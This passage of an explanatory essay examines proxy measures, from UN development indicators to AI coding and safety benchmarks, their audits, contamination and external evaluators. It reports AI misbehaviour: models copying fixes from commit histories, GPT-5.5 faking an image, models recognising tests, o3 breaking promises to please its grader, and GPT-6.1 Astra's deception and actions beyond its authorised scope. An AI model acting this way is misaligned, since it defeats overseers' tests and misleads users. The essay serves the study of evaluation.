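Stability is also less useful when the underlying answers are unreliable. Indicator 6.5.1 has three rounds of scores from 137 countries, but the questions changed between the first two rounds, and India's score rose from 45 to 75 in the next three years. India may have reformed its water management very quickly, or different people may have filled in the form. UNEP warns that more thorough consultation can affect a country's trend. An inaccurate indicator is easier to defend when its errors stay constant, and there is little reason to think the errors in 6.5.1 do.

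Adding an indicator while keeping the old one, as the 2020 review did for climate and justice, avoids most of the conflict. Countries keep their data series, and the new indicator covers what the old one missed. It also makes the list longer, which is why the 2025 rules discouraged it. The committee still allowed a small increase, from 231 indicators to 234. The requirement that data already exist was a greater obstacle to new indicators. The committee cited doubts about methods or data in 24 refusals and the extra burden on countries in only three.

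### The UN's own verdict

The committee's retrospective on the decade, which IAEG-SDGs presented in March 2026, calls the framework "on balance, a major achievement" but too complex for many countries. It wants the next set of goals to build on the existing indicators, with a smaller global core and separate lists for particular subjects and regions. Its eight recommendations, in brief, are:

1. Set clear, quantifiable targets, with statisticians involved from the start.
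2. Give everyone who develops indicators clear roles and open procedures.
3. Choose indicators that are conceptually clear, sound in method and affordable.
4. Put quality before volume, and fill the most important gaps first.
5. Give statistical offices long-term funding and clear mandates.
6. Let countries check the figures that agencies publish about them.
7. Tie the data to national planning and decisions.
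8. Explain methods and their limits to the public.

The retrospective traces several of the problems to a gap between political ambition and what statisticians could measure. Many of the 26 experts who wrote it helped to set up the indicators, which may be why they find much of the fault in the targets. Their explanation is reasonable for sustainable tourism and integrated water management. It doesn't fit the climate case, where the SDG list left out a total for carbon dioxide that was already on the MDG list.

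In their annex, the custodian agencies' statisticians are harsher about the reviews. They report "minimal substantive changes relative to the volume of work involved" and little engagement from outside the usual participants. They still find that yearly refinements and five-yearly reviews struck an adequate balance between stability and renewal, but for the future they favour continuous refinement over rigid review cycles.

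None of the eight recommendations is to test an indicator against an independent measure of the same target, although researchers found the contaminated wells and the missing pupils that way. The sixth deals with errors that international agencies introduce when they adjust or model a country's data, but the flattering figures on school enrolment and water management came from the governments themselves. With a shorter global list, tests against independent measures would cost less but be more necessary, since each goal would depend on fewer numbers.

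## SWE-bench Verified: a coding score that stood for programming ability

Companies that buy AI coding tools want to know how much of a programmer's work a model can do, and for about eighteen months many of them relied on a single percentage, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI released this set of 500 programming tasks in August 2024 with the makers of SWE-bench, an earlier and larger test. AI developers put the score in their launch announcements, and *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that it also appeared regularly in sales decks and executive briefings. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the score and recommended that other developers do the same.

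### How the test works

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, the website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Each task starts from an issue, meaning a bug report or a request, that the maintainers of one of 12 open-source projects have already dealt with. One issue concerned Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, which accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The test then runs as follows:

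1. The model receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project's code from before the fix.
2. It edits the code, and its set of edits is called a patch. The human fix for the Django bug changed only the last characters of two search patterns.
3. A program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. A username with a line break at the end would be a natural test here. The other set passes on the old code and shows whether the patch has broken anything else.
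4. The model solves the task only if every test passes, and its score is the share of tasks it solves.

Using the project's own tests makes grading easy and objective. But the project's programmers wrote those tests to check their own fix, without planning to grade anyone else's.

### A subset to correct an underestimate

OpenAI got involved because it thought the original scores were too low. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, counts unaided software engineering as one sign that a model could act autonomously, so a test that understated this ability would give false reassurance. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task whose hidden test required a warning message with the exact wording that programmers had settled on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

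OpenAI had 93 software developers examine 1,699 of the original tasks. Three developers checked each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, scored 16% on the original test and 33.2% on the new one, so changing the test alone doubled its score. OpenAI checked whether the new tasks were simply easier and found that scores had also risen among tasks of similar difficulty.

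Most of the tasks are small. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take an experienced programmer less than 15 minutes, and only 45 would take more than an hour. The score also depends on the scaffold, the software that lets a model search files and run commands. On another subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on its scaffold.

### Tests that rejected correct answers

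By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a difference of 30 tasks, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the remaining tasks were at fault. For the audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

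- In 49 tasks, the tests insist on a detail that the issue doesn't mention. The tests for one task look for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails.
- In 26 tasks, the tests check for extra features. One issue describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The other seven have assorted problems.

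The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that models often failed. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the 500, and the unaudited tasks may include more. Even 16% is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in June 2025. One of Epoch's reasons was that maintainers had accepted all the original fixes. That shows the fixes were good, but it doesn't show that someone who had read only the issue could have known what the tests required.

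Faulty tests matter more as models improve. GPT-4o failed 334 tasks, and the 82 tasks with faulty tests made up at most a quarter of those. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 tasks, and most of those failures could be due to faulty tests. The benchmark was therefore least informative about the best models, which people most wanted to compare.

If nothing could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Yet by April 2026 a model from Anthropic had reached 93.9%, according to Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, in *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, a Hacker News discussion of OpenAI's decision. That model failed only about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones. OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so some may have been passable. The model may have inferred what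 the tests required from the conventions of the surrounding code, and it may also have seen the answers.

### Answers in the training data

Contamination, or training on test items, can happen without any intent to cheat. Developers train their models on enormous amounts of public text and code. Django's bug reports, fixes and release notes are public, and so is SWE-bench itself. When OpenAI released the Verified subset, it warned that models were likely to be contaminated. In June 2025, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam warned in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* that the scores might overstate what models could do because the models were remembering instead of reasoning.

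OpenAI first noticed the problem in its GPT-5.2 model, which had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a setting in about version 4.1, a detail that could only have come from material written after the fix. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the gain in the best score over the previous six months.

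To look for contamination elsewhere, OpenAI had another model, GPT-5, question three models for up to 15 turns about each task. GPT-5 knew the correct fix and tried different ways to get the other model to reveal what it remembered. A separate judge model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models turned out to know some tasks in detail:

- GPT-5.2, given part of one sentence from an issue, produced the exact fix.
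- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identification number of the Django username task, reproduced details of the issue and the fix, down to the line numbers.

This is strong evidence that the models had been trained on some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not say how many. A model that remembered a fix may also have been able to work it out, since a good programmer could solve the username bug in minutes. OpenAI also reported evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had been trained on, but it did not estimate how much contamination had raised any model's score. Its published numbers therefore did not fully support its conclusion that further gains "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real ability.

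### What the maintainers would have accepted

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a more direct check on what the score means. It asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches as they would any other contribution. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and most had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

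METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, all of which had been accepted at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them on this review, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to allow for the reviewers' strictness. Suppose a model passes the tests on 70% of the issues, and the maintainers would accept its patches for 31%. Its adjusted acceptance rate is 31/68, or 46%, which is 24 points below its test score. The average gap METR found was also 24 points. After the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

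Some rejected patches were merely untidy, but others broke something else or didn't fix the bug. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a paper on stricter tests for the same kind of task, reports that one in five patches counted as solved are wrong, often because they work for the cases in the original tests but fail on others.

METR does not take its result as a limit on what models can do. A human contributor would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments, whereas the models had one attempt. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a patch for only one of those issues. OpenAI used a different standard to identify its 82 faulty tasks, which may be why the two findings seem to conflict. It asked whether a working fix could fail the tests, while the maintainers turned down many working fixes for other reasons.

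Much of the gap in the maintainer study comes from a proxy that was too narrow from the start, since passing the tests never meant that a maintainer would accept the code. It is less clear that the proxy got worse under pressure. In METR's data, the gap widened by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5, and the trend was statistically indistinguishable from zero among models that led the field at release. Contamination is good evidence that the score lost some of its meaning, but nobody has measured how much.

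### A replacement that lasted five months

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and had shown fewer signs of contamination. No model in OpenAI's checks could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision on each, finding 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately from the agents and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks were broken. Many faults were the same as in SWE-bench Verified, but some tests were too lax and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main fault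 in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Lax tests raise scores and strict ones lower them, so it is hard to say whether the published scores were too high or too low overall.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past changes). Keeping the fixes out of the training data would not have prevented this, because the models found the answers during the test.

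Newer benchmarks are meant to grade what maintainers care about. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, uses criteria that experienced maintainers wrote for deciding whether to accept code. A patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero. The best model scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on this one. Of six models, SWE-2 fell from third place to last, and the gap between first and last grew from about 8 points to 22. Which model looks best at programming, and by how much, still depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

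### Who could retire the score

The problems with SWE-bench Verified became public in this order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI releases the benchmark and warns of likely contamination |
| June 2025 | Liang and colleagues warn that models may be remembering answers |
| February 2026 | OpenAI publishes its audit, stops reporting the score and recommends SWE-Bench Pro |
| March 2026 | METR publishes the maintainers' verdicts |
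| July 2026 | OpenAI withdraws its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro |

OpenAI made its decision eighteen months after the first warning. WHO and UNICEF took about twelve years to get from the discovery of contaminated wells to a global baseline for a better water indicator. OpenAI could move quickly because it didn't need anyone's agreement, but no one else had to follow its decision. No one in AI has the authority that the UN Statistical Commission has over the SDG list.

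Press, whose team created the original benchmark, said in April that Verified was saturated but that developers who hadn't reached 93.9% could still improve. Epoch AI still lists the benchmark but now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Anthropic said in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged some tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro as possibly memorised. Ganhotra complains that developers keep publishing such scores anyway.

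Ganhotra proposes that nobody publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would list the tasks reviewers had rejected and any unstated requirements in the tests, and give a second score on the clean tasks. OpenAI published its reviewers' verdicts on every task in 2024, but it released no task-by-task verdicts from either 2026 audit. If it had, anyone with a model's old results could have removed the faulty tasks and recalculated the score in an afternoon.

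Private tests reduce the risk of contamination, and OpenAI wants more of them, but outsiders can't check them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5% for the previous model. It did not disclose what the tasks were or how they were vetted.

### Measures closer to real work

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients once paid professionals to do, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or building a web application. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, one of the index's two makers, puts the best score at 15.8% by mid-2026. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the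 best score to 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

In the autumn of 2025, the best models solved more than 70% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but could complete only one freelance project in 40. Part of that difference arises because many of the projects involve drawing, sound or video. But anyone who used the coding score to estimate how much paid work AI could do would have greatly overestimated it.

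The same person would have been right about the direction, because AI models became much better at programming while their scores on SWE-bench Verified rose. METR's maintainers also accepted more patches from newer models. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had taken 30 hours to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check, which faulty unit tests can't explain. Some of the rise on the Remote Labor Index comes from better conditions. The Center for AI Safety has since given agents stronger software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticises the work until it approves it or the budget runs out. These changes are unlikely to account for most of a sixteenfold increase.

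Human judges are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an automated one. It adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on four older models, which had succeeded on 3.3% of projects overall, and then tried it on two newer ones:

| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but overstated the new ones' success two- to threefold. The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the judge's poor command of professional software. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D model to discover this. The AI critic may have increased the overstatement, since work that one AI agent has approved is likely to contain faults that another would miss.

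A score can also rank models in the wrong order or hide a difference between them. Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standard it expects of its staff. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average of 65% for both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. By November, both companies had released new versions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

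Neither model met the staff standard on any task. They tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, which rarely lowers the score on a test with one correct answer. The 17 points come from one small organisation's work, though, and a similar trial at a law firm or hospital might rank the two models the other way round.

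## Safety benchmarks: what a good safety score shows

A company that buys an AI coding tool learns within weeks how well it programs. Everyday use reveals much less about whether a model is safe, because serious failures are rare and some would do great harm. Developers and regulators therefore rely on tests. A safety score also has to support a broader claim than a coding score does, namely that the model will behave acceptably in situations nobody has tried.

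### What the tests score

Some safety benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. One of them, HarmBench, contains 410 behaviours that break laws or social norms. Testers often combine the requests with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. The score is the share of attempts that fail. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would score 100%.

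TruthfulQA tests truthfulness with 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. MACHIAVELLI tests conduct by having the model play text adventure games and recording how much it seeks power and harms others. Newer tests of conduct simulate office or programming work and check whether the model stays within its instructions and honestly reports what it did.

BBQ tests for bias. This item is invented but follows BBQ's format:

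> A 25-year-old and a 70-year-old applied for a job at a software company. Which of them was bad with computers?

The model can choose the 25-year-old, the 70-year-old or "not enough information", which is the right answer. Suppose it answers 100 such questions and gets 80 right, an accuracy of 80%. In 15 of its 20 errors it picks the person the stereotype suggests, and in the other five it picks the other person. A simple measure of its bias is the difference between the two kinds of error, or 10 answers in 100. A model that guessed at random would be much less accurate but would show almost no bias.

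BBQ also has a second version of each question that supplies the missing facts. For example, it might add that the 25-year-old couldn't find the power button. The right answer is then the 25-year-old, and the question mostly tests reading comprehension.

### Undefined and disputed concepts

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers build benchmarks for language models in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", and found 2,189 matches. An AI model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts read those papers, kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

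They found that 78.2% of the papers defined the concept they set out to measure, but judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. So about 22% of the papers gave no definition, 37% gave a contested one and 41% gave one that most researchers would accept.

Alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model acts as people intend, made up 8% of the total and often fell into the disputed group. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. Some people think a model should tell a drug user which doses are dangerous, and others think it should refuse. They could agree on what a model said and still disagree about whether its harmlessness score should go up or down.

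The experts also found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If one model refuses 95% of 400 harmful requests and another refuses 93%, they differ by eight requests. Two equally safe models would differ by at least that much by chance nearly a quarter of the time.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define precisely the concept they want to measure and keep unrelated skills, such as following a strict answer format, out of the score. Makers should use a representative sample of all possible questions and explain the limits of any older data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, report uncertainty, study the errors that models make, and justify the link between the test and the concept. Of the papers reviewed, 53.4% offered some such justification.

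These figures depend on the experts' judgement. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review covers only conference papers, so it provides little evidence about the in-house tests that AI companies use to decide whether to release a model.

### Safety scores that tracked capability

Even a well-defined safety test may mostly measure something else. In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how far safety scores simply followed general capability. Their method had three steps:

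1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sum along which the models differ most, turned these into one capability score per model. It captured 71% of the variation.
2. They scored the same models on safety benchmarks, reversing some scales so that a higher number always meant a safer model.
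3. They calculated the rank correlation between the two. It is 1 if both scores put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. These are some of the results for safety:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
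| TruthfulQA | Rejects common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, with the facts supplied | Answers from those facts | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| HarmBench, with human-written jailbreaks | Resists the jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| BBQ, with the facts missing | Avoids stereotyped guesses | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does little harm in text adventures | −0.50 |
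| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks had a high correlation with capability. A developer could have improved its scores on those by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety. The version of BBQ with the facts supplied was included only for comparison, but Google DeepMind and other developers reported scores on it as a safety result.

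Tests of calibration show how this can happen. A model is well calibrated if it is right on 70% of the questions where its stated confidence is 70%. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and its stated confidence is always 90%, while another is right 60% of the time and its stated confidence is always 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. In the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20.

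With only 26 models, the smaller correlations are imprecise. The −0.31 correlation for jailbreaks is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.1, and the range would be wider if models from the same family tend to score alike. The difference between TruthfulQA and the jailbreak test is too large for chance to explain.

A measure can rise with capability and still measure safety. Experienced pilots are better at most parts of flying and also crash less, but the crash rate still measures safety. Ren and colleagues largely accept this. They argue that if a benchmark does capture a safety property, a high correlation with capability suggests that the property will improve as models become more capable, so safety researchers should work on something else. Their finding is therefore mainly about who deserves credit for a rising score and where to direct research. A hospital that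 wants a truthful model has little reason to care whether the truthfulness came from safety work or a larger training run.

A test's correlation with capability can't by itself establish what the test measures. WMDP correlates with capability more strongly than TruthfulQA does, though in the opposite direction, and it is still a reasonable measure of dangerous knowledge. A test scored by coin tosses would have almost no correlation with capability, but it would be worthless. The WMDP result does, however, show why a rising TruthfulQA score is weak evidence that a model is safer overall. The same increase in capability that makes the model more truthful also gives it more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

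Psychologists check that a test agrees with other tests of the same concept (convergent validity) and does not agree too closely with tests of different concepts (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. Ren and colleagues' method resembles the second check. In their sample, more capable models were somewhat easier to jailbreak, but those models are now long out of date. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes this to new safety training. So a correlation from one generation of models may not hold once developers start working on the problem.

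Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability. A developer could also report how a model compares with others of equal capability, but Ren and colleagues doubt that such conventions last. Image recognition researchers once had safety metrics that controlled for capability, but later work gradually moved away from them.

### A test subject that can recognise the test

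An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently, even when the test is independent. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. By contrast, testing a well doesn't change whether its water is contaminated, and an independent survey could get around the enrolment figures that Kenya's schools apparently inflated. Evaluation awareness can occur even when the test questions were not in the model's training data, because the model may recognise a new question as a test without knowing the answer.

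A model's ability to recognise tests could distort its safety score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations when it doesn't suspect a test, always behaves well when it does, and recognises half of its tests. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 5%. Its successor misbehaves in 20% of situations under the same conditions but recognises 90% of its tests, so its measured rate is 2%. The safety score rises from 95% to 98%, even though the successor misbehaves twice as often outside tests.

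Developers report some evidence of such awareness in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), says that the model showed more signs of knowing that OpenAI was evaluating it. OpenAI also announced that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. That improvement may be real, but it may also come partly from the model realising more often that the workplace was simulated. The score alone can't show how much each explanation contributes.

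*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises what Anthropic found when it looked inside its models for awareness of grading. In about 5% of a sample of training episodes, a monitor that reads the network's internal activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers, though neither the prompts nor the model's writing had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed that model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was affecting what the model did.

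These results come from training, so they don't show that the models behaved better during safety tests. A model might also recognise a test and behave as it would anywhere else. Still, a developer can no longer assume that a capable model treats a test as an ordinary task.

### Training that can teach a model to please its grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two kinds of model behave the same way.

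Højmark and colleagues, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to test whether a model follows the grader's preferences or those of OpenAI's leadership. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. Both copies then did a programming task in which they could keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the job. The first copy should break the promise more often than the second if the model follows the grader, and less often if it follows OpenAI's leadership.

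The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run aimed at capability with no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Each figure comes from about 300 runs. The gap grew from 16 percentage points in the early version to 78 in the late one. Switching the documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and raised them nearly 70-fold in the late one.

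To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. They also repeated the o3 experiment with pure style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader. Comparisons that left the grader out, such as users against leadership, changed much less during training, so it is unlikely that the later versions had merely become more responsive to documents of any kind.

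The exact percentages depend on the documents. Both early copies broke the promise much less often than the same model had before it read any of them, and the researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. The o3 versions also differed from the product OpenAI released, and the experiments cover only coding tasks. Safety training might remove the tendency or teach the model that graders of safety tests reward good conduct.

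That second possibility makes a good safety score weaker evidence. Suppose half of all candidate models are reliably honest, the other half are honest only when they believe a grader rewards it, and both kinds pass 95% of the honesty tests. Learning that a model passed would leave the chance that it is reliably honest at one half. To tell the two kinds apart, a tester needs a situation in which they would act differently, and Højmark and colleagues had to alter a model's beliefs to create one.

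Their study is also better evidence of optimisation pressure than most of the development cases, because the researchers compared versions from the same training run and saw the gap widen as training went on. No comparable series of tests exists for the wells.

### Failed tests that stopped a release

Companies do sometimes act on bad results. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what someone had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

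In *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Kanchwala (2026) reports that Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it reported the actions it had taken. The model was supposed to carry out more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). So scores on the two tests did not simply rise with capability in this case, although one pair of models can't establish a correlation.

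A failure on a safety benchmark is more informative than a pass. If a model deceives its testers, the deception is real whatever the reason for it, and a model that adjusts its behavior to please its grader would not fail on purpose. The failure could still come from a badly built test, as many failures on SWE-bench Verified did, but a developer can check by looking at the individual cases.

Stopping the release of a model that fails a safety test doesn't make the next pass more convincing, however. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a company's tests. If the company trains up to five such models, one after another, and releases the first to pass, it has a 67% chance of releasing an unsafe model. This assumes the company changes nothing that matters between attempts. If it finds and fixes the cause of the failure, the next pass is stronger evidence of safety.

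OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. A single overall safety score would probably have hidden the problem, because the models had improved elsewhere.

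Tests of dangerous capability can also delay a release, even when the results are inconclusive. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. In response, the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI has since added an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it.

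### Evaluators inside the companies

In all these cases the company chose the tests and decided what counted as failing. Outside groups had usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is not enough. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before release, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and a model may recognise that someone is testing it.

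METR had already gone further in an earlier exercise, which ran from mid-February to mid-March 2026 and assessed the risks of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. It also says that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets readers judge how much the missing material matters.

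Anthropic announced a longer-term arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with a pilot, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four participating organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each work within an agreed scope and publish their own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

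Two of the four have described their plans. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, or their own or their successors' alignment. The six will look at training, evaluations and internal use. Apollo Research has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, so if OpenAI withholds something from the six, Apollo Research can at least tell readers what its evidence doesn't cover.

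Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce wants to find out how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The review checks the measure itself, and the UN committee's recommendations for development indicators include no such check. It could show that a test is too narrow or that its scoring is faulty. Finding out whether good scores predict good conduct requires evidence from real work, which Apollo Research's study of internal use is better placed to provide.

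Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but agrees that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

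The restrictions matter because the access is meant for finding problems that the company's own tests missed. OpenAI may not know in advance where those problems are, so an evaluator with a fixed scope could miss them too. The evaluators also depend on the companies' cooperation. Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI before, including on the o3 study, which gives it useful experience but also a relationship to protect. A government, by contrast, can't choose which custodian agency checks its SDG figures.

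## Training compute and perplexity: limits on AI set by one number

Testing a model thoroughly is expensive, so lawmakers want a cheap way to decide which models need it. The European Union and California use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another number, perplexity, as the basis for limits that no developer would cross. Both numbers are proxies for how capable a model is, and therefore how dangerous it might be.

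### Compute thresholds in law

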